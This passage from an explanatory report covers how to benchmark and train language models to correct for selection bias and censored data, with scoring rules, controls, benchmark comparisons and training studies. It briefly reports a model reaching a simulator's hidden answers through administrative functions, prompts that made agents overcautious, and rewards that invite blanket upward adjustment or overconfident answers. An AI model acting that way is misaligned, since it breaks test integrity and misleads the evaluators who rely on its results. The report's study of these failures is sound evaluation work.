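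A score between 0 and 1 doesn't always mean a partial correction. If a model counts the six working devices as failures at 12 months, it gets 92/10 = 9.2 months and scores 0.23. That is a different mistake from correcting too little, so the tester should list recognisable wrong answers like this one in advance.

There can also be more than one naive estimate. In the first task of Enke's experiment, the correct estimate was 103.3. People would answer 120 if they averaged the four visible numbers, or 113.3 if they remembered the two hidden numbers but assumed they were typical. The tester has to choose a scale beforehand too, because an answer of 14 months scores 0.5 in months but 0.67 on a logarithmic scale, and the logarithmic scale is often more natural for lifetimes.

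An average score can hide a mix of full corrections and no correction at all. This was true of Enke's participants, so for each one he found the degree of neglect that matched the most of that participant's answers to within 0.05. A tester could do the same for each model, or publish the distribution of scores.

### When the naive and correct answers nearly coincide

The score becomes unstable when the two estimates are close. Suppose nine devices fail after an average of 5 months, and a tenth is still working when it is lost in the post after 1 month. The correct estimate is 46/9, or 5.11 months. An answer of 5.5 months is only about 8% too high, but it scores 0.5/0.11 = 4.5.

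Enke had this problem with his measure of neglect, which equals one minus the correction score. It should lie between 0 and 1, but across 5,416 answers it ranged from −21 to 12.7. He used medians in some analyses, and in others he capped or dropped values below −3 or above 3.

A tester who simulates the data can avoid most of the problem by requiring a large gap between the two estimates. The tester still needs items with little or no gap as controls, but should report their errors in months or per cent.

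Another option is to plot the model's adjustment against the justified adjustment for every item and fit a line. The line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0 if the model always corrects halfway, and a slope of 0 and an intercept of 9 if it adds 9 months to everything. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) used a slope of this kind to compare actual with expected changes in belief, and found that all the models it tested, which are now old, changed their beliefs too little. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) used regression in a similar way to estimate how much weight each person gives to background probabilities.

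### Making constant warnings costly

Unselected controls expose a model that warns of bias in every answer, provided that the score subtracts false alarms:

recognition score = share of filtered items with a warning − share of complete items with a warning

A model scores 0 if it always warns or never warns. The items with complete lists must make clear that the lists are complete, since otherwise it is sensible to ask whether they are.

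Controls also show whether a new prompt has improved a model's judgement or only made it more cautious. When Peng and colleagues told agents that a justified stop counted as finishing the task, the top-ranked agent's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on steps where it should stop, but fell from 82% to 67% on steps where it should continue.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a related control in which the researchers broke every association in a dataset. Their agent sometimes still concluded that a strong relationship existed. A model that reports selection bias in a complete record makes a similar mistake, because its conclusion doesn't depend on the evidence.

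### Grading a range

When the data don't identify a single answer, a model should respond with a sharp range, which contains every value consistent with the data and no others. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes such bounds as the limit of what can be learned from the observed data.

For the clinic in the first section, where 40 of 100 patients didn't reply, the sharp range for the share in poor health was 30–70%. A grader can measure how much of that range an answer covers and how much of the answer lies inside it.

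| Model's answer | Share of the sharp range covered | Share of the answer inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 30–70% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–60% | 50% | 100% |
| 0–100% | 100% | 40% |
| Exactly 50% | 0% | 100% |

An answer needs both figures to be high. Someone who says only that the data can't settle the question deserves credit for recognition, but has missed that the share must be between 30% and 70%.

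These items need controls too. If the clinic had instead picked 60 of its 100 patients at random and all 60 had replied, the best estimate would be 50%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%. An answer of 30–70% would be too wide.

### Marking recognition, method and number separately

The final number alone can't show where a model went wrong, or whether it was right for a good reason. The table shows the marks for five possible replies to the version with six working devices.

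| Reply | Notices the filter | Sound method | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 months" | No | No | 0 |
| "Survivorship bias is possible. The mean is 5 months" | Yes | No | 0 |
| Counts the working devices as failures at 12 months and answers 9.2 | No | No | 0.23 |
| Divides total time on test by failures, but slips and answers 20 | Yes | Yes | 0.83 |
| "23 months, which is typical of such devices" | No | No | 1 |

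*BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on recent biomedical studies, acknowledges that a wrong analysis can produce the right result and that a defensible analysis can produce a result outside the permitted margin.

In DMAIC-Bench, agents reported the decisive check correctly at 272 steps where they should have stopped, but they still took the wrong route at 201 of them. The benchmark counts running an invalid analysis as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed the reports separately estimated that 47% of such decisions led to a report that relied on invalid evidence (interval 31% to 61%).

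Scoring should depend more on the model's final claim than on the steps before it, because computing the naive estimate is good practice if the analyst then compares it with the corrected one.

Evaluators should also score every stage on every item, even when the final answer is wrong. Suppose a model notices the filter in 60 of 100 items and gets 30 final answers right, 28 of them among those 60. Measuring recognition only on the items with right answers would give 93% (28 of 30) instead of 60%. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats this kind of restriction as a selection problem.

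### The true value or the best estimate

In a simulation, the tester knows both the true value and the best estimate from the filtered data, and the two usually differ. In Enke's first task, the true average was 96.7, but the best estimate from what participants knew was 103.3. If the true value were the standard, a participant who reasoned perfectly would score only 0.71.

It is therefore fairer to judge a single answer against the best estimate than against the true value. The true value is useful for checking the tester's own method. Over thousands of simulated datasets, that method's estimates should be close to the truth on average, and its 95% intervals should contain the truth about 95% of the time. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* makes a similar point about probabilities, for which a single yes-or-no outcome is a noisy standard.

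In small samples, even the best estimate is debatable. The estimate of 23 months has a 95% interval of about 10 to 68 months, so 14 could be a reasonable answer given a prior expectation that such devices last about a year. With 1,000 devices, of which 400 fail after an average of 5 months and 600 still work at 12 months, the estimate is still 23 months but the interval is only about 21 to 25, so 14 is clearly wrong.

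Additional data narrow the interval less under truncation. If a log contains 400 failures with the same average and the number of other devices is unknown, the interval is still about 9 to 18 months. The margin of error allowed for a model's answer should therefore differ between versions of the same item.

### Memorised puzzles and leaked answers

Famous examples such as Wald's bombers and the Monty Hall problem mostly test whether a model remembers the answer. New stories help separate reasoning from memory, and so do familiar-looking puzzles whose usual answer is wrong, such as the golden sheep puzzle.

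File and column names can also reveal the rule, as the scenario names in CausalGame did. A model given a file called "lifetimes_censored.csv" doesn't have to recognise the censoring itself. An agent with a command line may find much more. Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in a coding framework, called administrative functions that returned the simulator's true settings. DMAIC-Bench keeps its answer key in a separate container that agents can't reach. It also helps to run some items without the data file, because a model that still gives the right number must have got it elsewhere.

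### Graders and missing answers

A program can check a model's final number. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark scored this way. It plants errors in clean tables and computes each correct answer from a repaired copy. It is harder to grade automatically whether the model noticed the selection and how it corrected for it, because a program can't easily tell a real diagnosis from a routine disclaimer.

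If another language model marks the replies, it needs the true selection rule and a separate question for each stage. The tester can check this grader by mixing in replies with known marks, like the five in the table above. Agreement between several graders doesn't show that their marks are right, because they may share a weakness. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) offers a test of whether two models fail together more often than expected, and whether they then choose the same wrong answer. People still need to mark a random sample of the replies.

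Excluding failed runs can introduce selection into the test's own results. Chen and colleagues excluded failed runs from their survival averages, including many in which DeepSeek V4 Pro probed the simulator but never submitted a valid design. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which software silently cut off model outputs, which produced a false but highly significant result. The researchers changed the software to record these cutoffs explicitly.

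Worst-case limits show how much missing answers could change a result. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models for anchoring (undue reliance on the first information seen) using two versions of 200 cases. Claude Fable 5 gave no answer in 40 cases of one version and 34 of the other, so its anchoring effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 percentage points. The width of that range, 37 points, is the sum of the shares missing from the two versions (20% and 17%). Claude Haiku 4.5 had three missing answers, and its range was 20.0 to 21.5 points.

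### How many items

If a model gets about half of the matched sets right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points with 25 sets, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. Detecting small differences between models therefore requires large tests. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on a public leaderboard and found that for 391 of them, the claim that one model beat the next lacked statistical support.

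Those margins assume independent sets. Ten wordings of one device story are closer to one item than to ten, and running the same prompt three times measures only how much the model's answers vary. Min and colleagues account for dependence within pairs by resampling whole pairs when they calculate intervals for CROWN-QA. A selection test should likewise resample all items that share a dataset or story as a group.

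### What existing benchmarks cover

The table compares five benchmarks and Enke's experiment with people against this design. DMAIC-Bench and RADAR cover other data flaws, so their controls are valid checks and clean tables. The CausalPitfalls entry refers to its task on Berkson's paradox.

| Test | Same data, different rule | Varies how openly it signals the problem | Has controls without the problem | Scores the size of the correction | Marks reasoning separately |
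|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-QA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| CausalPitfalls | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| CausalGame | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DMAIC-Bench | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| RADAR | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Enke | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

RADAR includes missing data among its five types of data flaw, but it is less like a selection test than this may suggest. The missing data are blank cells in at most 10% of rows. Dropping a flawed row can be the right repair in RADAR, but dropping incomplete rows is a mistake when the data are censored.

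*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) covers all three kinds of missingness and measures numerical error, but only in the values that models fill in for individual cells. These errors can cancel out in an average, or they can all be in the same direction and bias it.

None of the five benchmarks for language models checks whether a numerical estimate changes by the right amount when only the selection rule changes. None grades a model's stated range against the sharp range, or compares answers to the same item when the rule is stated, when it is implied, and when the model can discover it with a query. A non-exhaustive search found no other benchmark that does all three.

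## How models can be trained to correct for selection

The matched sets in the last section could also serve as training data, because a simulator can provide the right answer to every item. So far, researchers have mostly trained models on problems where someone has already identified the filter.

### A loss function for sold-out days

During training, a loss function scores a model's predictions, and the training procedure adjusts the model to lower that score. If the loss treats sales as demand, the model learns to predict sales. Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control*, instead used the likelihood for censored data from the first section. If the model gives demand a density f and a cumulative probability F, the loss for a day with stock x and sales s is

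- −log f(s) if some stock was left over
- −log(1 − F(x)) if everything sold.

Suppose a bakery sells all 100 of its loaves one day. A model that gave demand above 100 a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30, while one that gave it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Training therefore moves the model towards predicting higher demand, even though the data don't include how many customers left without bread.

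The ordering system then uses the model to fill in plausible figures for the hidden demand on sold-out days, each above that day's stock, and orders the amount that would have been best for the completed record. The trainable part is a small network that uses the output of Chronos-2, a general time-series model, so this is not a language model.

In simulations, the system did about as well as a standard Bayesian method that was given the right family of demand curves. A simpler rule, which fitted demand only to periods with stock left over, had much higher costs when stockouts were frequent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the simpler rule also never places larger orders to get more information about demand.

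Mukherjee and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the total extra cost compared with always placing the best order. One part of the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods, so its average per period falls towards zero. The other part depends on the model's prediction errors. If the error per period stays constant, this part grows at least as fast as the number of periods, so the average extra cost need not fall to zero.

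The proof also assumes that the system always has some minimum chance of placing the largest possible order, which would meet any demand. If the bakery never bakes more than 100 loaves, a model that predicts hidden demand will stop at 101 can have the same loss as one that predicts it will reach 300. Even with a 10% chance of the largest order, the guaranteed limit on the hidden error is at least ten times the error visible in the sales data. The tested system can place the largest order during three warm-up periods but then follows the model's suggestions, so it doesn't obviously meet the assumption.

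### Asking which patient will die first

A language model usually learns from examples with a right answer, but a censored patient has no known survival time to use as the answer. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* avoids this problem with LLMSurvival, a method in which the model compares descriptions of two patients and predicts which of them will die first, or break a bone first.

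As with the concordance index, a pair of patients is usable only if one had the event while the other was still under observation without it. In the sampled training pairs, the second patient was censored in 78.5% of pairs for deaths in intensive care and 95.7% for fractures, so dropping censored patients would have removed most of the comparisons.

The researchers fine-tuned two general language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model scores a new patient by comparing that patient with 50 others from the training data. A score of 0.8 means the model predicts that the new patient will have the event before 40 of those 50.

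| Method | Concordance, intensive care | Concordance, fractures |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSurvival with Llama | 0.776 | 0.742 |
| Cox model | 0.753 | 0.737 |
| Best of three deep-learning methods | 0.770 | 0.730 |
| Established clinical score | 0.746 | 0.660 |

The gains over the statistical methods are small and their 95% intervals overlap. When the researchers replaced the language model with logistic regression but kept the pairs, performance fell clearly for intensive care and slightly for fractures, so the pairing doesn't explain the whole result. They don't report results for a language model trained without the censored patients, which would have shown how much those patients helped.

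Pairing also doesn't correct for patients leaving observation for reasons related to their health. In the intensive care data, patients who left the unit alive appear to count as censored at discharge. Someone who recovers and leaves on day 2 can't form a pair with anyone who dies later, so the patients who recover fastest contribute the fewest comparisons.

A script chooses the usable pairs of patients, so the language model sees two ordinary descriptions and never has to handle censoring itself. It learns to rank patients by risk, which doesn't prepare it to estimate a mean survival time from a table in which some records stop early.

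### Training on simulated filters

The method that Arruda and colleagues used to estimate infection rates in Munich is more general, because it needs only a simulation of the filter. They train a specialised statistical network, not a language model, on many simulated populations, each filtered by the selection rule. The network learns to recover the values that produced each population. The researchers call the method "amortized" because, once trained, the network can analyse new datasets in seconds.

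One of their applications simulates a study of how COVID-19 spreads within households. Under three different selection rules, households entered the study after any member tested positive, only after a child did, or only after an adult did. The network received a label for the rule along with the data, and it recovered the true values under all three. A conventional analysis that assumed the first rule was accurate under that rule and biased under the other two. This shows that a single network can learn different corrections for different selection rules, at least when its input includes the rule.

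The results can be badly wrong if the simulated filter doesn't match the real one. In a heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, some people died without anyone knowing whether they had developed dementia. A network trained on complete simulated records underestimated the risk of death, while a naive Cox model tended to overestimate it. Analysts therefore can't assume that ignoring the filter always shifts the estimate in the same direction.

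Arruda and colleagues detect such a mismatch by training a second program to distinguish the network's estimates, paired with the data, from simulated pairs. A score of 0.5 means the program can't tell them apart. The Framingham score was about 0.65, not significantly different from 0.5, when the simulation included the missing dementia records, and close to 1.0 when it left them out.

They write that a wrong selection rule "does not remain silent", but this is too optimistic. Suppose that devices have a mean life of 10 months, and that a device lasting t months enters a log with probability exp(−t/10). The density of the logged lifetimes is then proportional to

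exp(−t/10) × exp(−t/10) = exp(−t/5)

A complete record of devices with a mean life of 5 months would look exactly the same, so no test of the logged lifetimes could reveal the mistake, however many devices the log contains.

| Study | What the researchers trained | Where the selection rule came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | A network attached to a time-series model | Stock levels and a sold-out flag |
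| LLMSurvival | General language models, for one type of question | A script that chose the pairs |
| Arruda and colleagues | A specialised statistical network | The simulation and, for households, a label |

All three show that a model can learn to correct for selection, or can learn from censored cases, when people supply the selection rule, but none shows that a chatbot would notice a filter in a spreadsheet without help.

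### Best guesses as training answers

Language models can also learn from simulated problems. The designer must choose whether to train the model to give the true value, which is known in a simulation, or the best estimate from the evidence the model is shown.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on a task with no filter. A model recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user preferred, and tries again with new flights. It has to infer how much the user cares about things like price and duration. The researchers trained one version of each model on the user's actual choices and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are often wrong in the early rounds.

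| Accuracy after five rounds | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Trained on the correct answers | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| Trained on the assistant's best guesses | 76% | 75% | 68% |

The ideal assistant itself scored 81%. Training models on its guesses also improved their recommendations for hotels and web shopping, which were not in the training data.

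The best guesses probably work better as training targets because they reflect what the evidence supports, while a correct answer can depend on facts missing from the model's input. For the device record with six survivors, this suggests training the model to answer 23 months, even if the true mean life of the simulated devices was 15 months.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on correct answers contained more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. This resembles the gap between recognising selection and correcting for it, since in both cases a model can have relevant information without using it.

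*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to thousands of different stories. A language model writes a story, for example about a sports contest or a patient, and then turns it into a program that simulates the situation. The program calculates the probability of each possible answer, and these probabilities become the training target. Training Llama 3 8B on sports stories alone also reduced its errors on healthcare stories.

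A selection step would be easy to add to such programs, but none of these studies added one. The main danger is that a program leaves this step out. For the six-survivor record, such a program would calculate about 5 months, and training would then teach the model that this naive estimate is the right answer. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* warns more broadly that what a model learns from simulations may not transfer if they poorly reflect how real data arise.

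 That review, from 2026, adds that such training has mainly served prediction, and that methods for measuring uncertainty are still an open problem.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem several times, and training makes the kinds of responses that earned a reward more likely. Simulated data suit this method because a program can check the answers.

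In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on probability problems about networks of ten causally linked variables. The models earned most of the reward only if their probabilities were within about 0.01 of the right answer. For the two larger models, reinforcement learning on one type of question improved answers to other types more than training on the answers alone did.

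The method failed when a model began with too little skill. The 3-billion-parameter model rarely got a step-by-step calculation right, and after training it mostly stopped calculating and guessed. Models of every size struggled with counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different.

A model's initial skill affects how often it has a success to learn from. Lu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts per problem. With that many attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success, but a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 3% chance. A model that almost never checks how a data file was produced would therefore rarely earn a reward for checking.

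Models may already be skilled enough to learn from problems that state how the data were filtered, since Dettki and colleagues found that most models showed strong explaining away when told that the shared effect had occurred. A designer could start training with such problems and gradually make the clues to the filter less obvious.

A non-exhaustive search found no study that trains a language model on problems that differ only in their selection rule. CausalGame could be a starting point, because Chen and colleagues built versions with and without selection. But an agent trained on the antenna trap might learn only to leave antennas without armour, so the harmful component would have to change from game to game.

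### Learning to correct too much

If 90% of the training problems contain a filter that hides high values, a model can earn most of the reward by always adjusting its estimate upwards. Using Du and colleagues' marking scheme for Berkson's paradox as a reward would cause a similar problem, because a model could learn to dismiss real associations as well as spurious ones.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on problems that included cues, such as a claim that most people chose a certain answer. These cues supported the right answer as often as a wrong one, so following them brought no advantage. Training on claims about majority opinion also made the model more resistant to appeals to authority.

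A model should ignore such claims but use real information about selection. Training problems should therefore include words like "survivors" in cases where the correct adjustment is upward, downward or zero, so that the answer depends on how the data arose and not on the wording.

Balanced training can also teach a model the wrong rate of filtering. Suppose that a certain heading appears on 60% of filtered records and 20% of complete ones. If half the training records are filtered, a record with that heading has a 75% chance of being filtered. If only 10% of records are filtered in actual use, the chance is 25%. A model that learned the 75% figure would overestimate how likely records with that heading are to be filtered.

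Rewards can also discourage a model from saying that the data are not enough to answer a question. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, and describes an alternative that also rewards accurate statements of confidence. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that training with verifiable rewards can lead a model to answer confidently where it previously abstained. For the clinic where 40 of 100 patients didn't reply, training should therefore reward a model for giving the range of 30–70%, not for happening to guess the simulated truth.

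### When only some cases earn a reward

Training on real outcomes can introduce its own selection problem. A lender can reward a model's default predictions only for loans the lender granted, just as a forecasting model can receive rewards only for questions that have resolved. In the earlier example, 60 of 600 accepted applicants defaulted. The model receives the same reward whether it predicts a 10% or a 40% default rate for the 400 refused applicants.

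Training on more of the observed cases doesn't necessarily correct for selection. *Flow Matching with Missing Data* (2026), which studies models that generate data, found that training on observed values without correcting for selection became more biased as selection grew stronger, even when recorded facts fully explained which values were missing.

The condition in the inventory proof suggests a better approach, observing some of the cases the usual rule would hide. Suppose the lender grants loans to a random 20 of the 400 applicants it would have refused, and 6 of them default. The estimated default rate for all 1,000 applicants is then (60 + 0.3 × 400) / 1,000, or 18%. Even with only 20 such loans, the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 28%, much narrower than the 6% to 46% the original data allow. However, the lender loses money on the extra defaults.

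### Code, checklists and statistical tools

Language models may not need training to do the arithmetic, because standard software can already fit a censored survival model. They could also use the network from Arruda and colleagues as a tool.

Zhang and colleagues offer a rare comparison between training a model and using a tool, although their task involves no selection. On new sports stories, the trained Llama model's answers had an R² of 0.775 with people's answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The untrained model scored 0.509, and an earlier system in which a language model writes and runs a program for each story scored 0.769. The trained model therefore agreed with people about as well as the earlier system did, without running a program for every question.

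Letting a model reason can help more than training it. On two of the three question types Lu and colleagues tested, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step beat a trained model that answered directly.

Code helps less if a model doesn't recognise that the data need correcting. In tests by Du and colleagues, scores on Berkson's paradox stayed low even when the models could write code. A checklist can prompt the model to check for this, but the prompting results for CROWN-QA showed that extra caution can also lead a model to flag complete records as possibly incomplete.

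A tool could be designed so that the model can't skip the question. Consider a function that estimates mean life from the four failure times of 2, 4, 5 and 9 months in a 12-month test. If the number of devices still running is an optional input that defaults to zero, a model that never thinks about survivors will get 5 months. If the input is compulsory and the model enters "unknown", the function could instead return

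estimated mean life = 5 + 3n months

where n is the number of devices still running. The model would then have to find out n, or tell the user that the answer depends on it.
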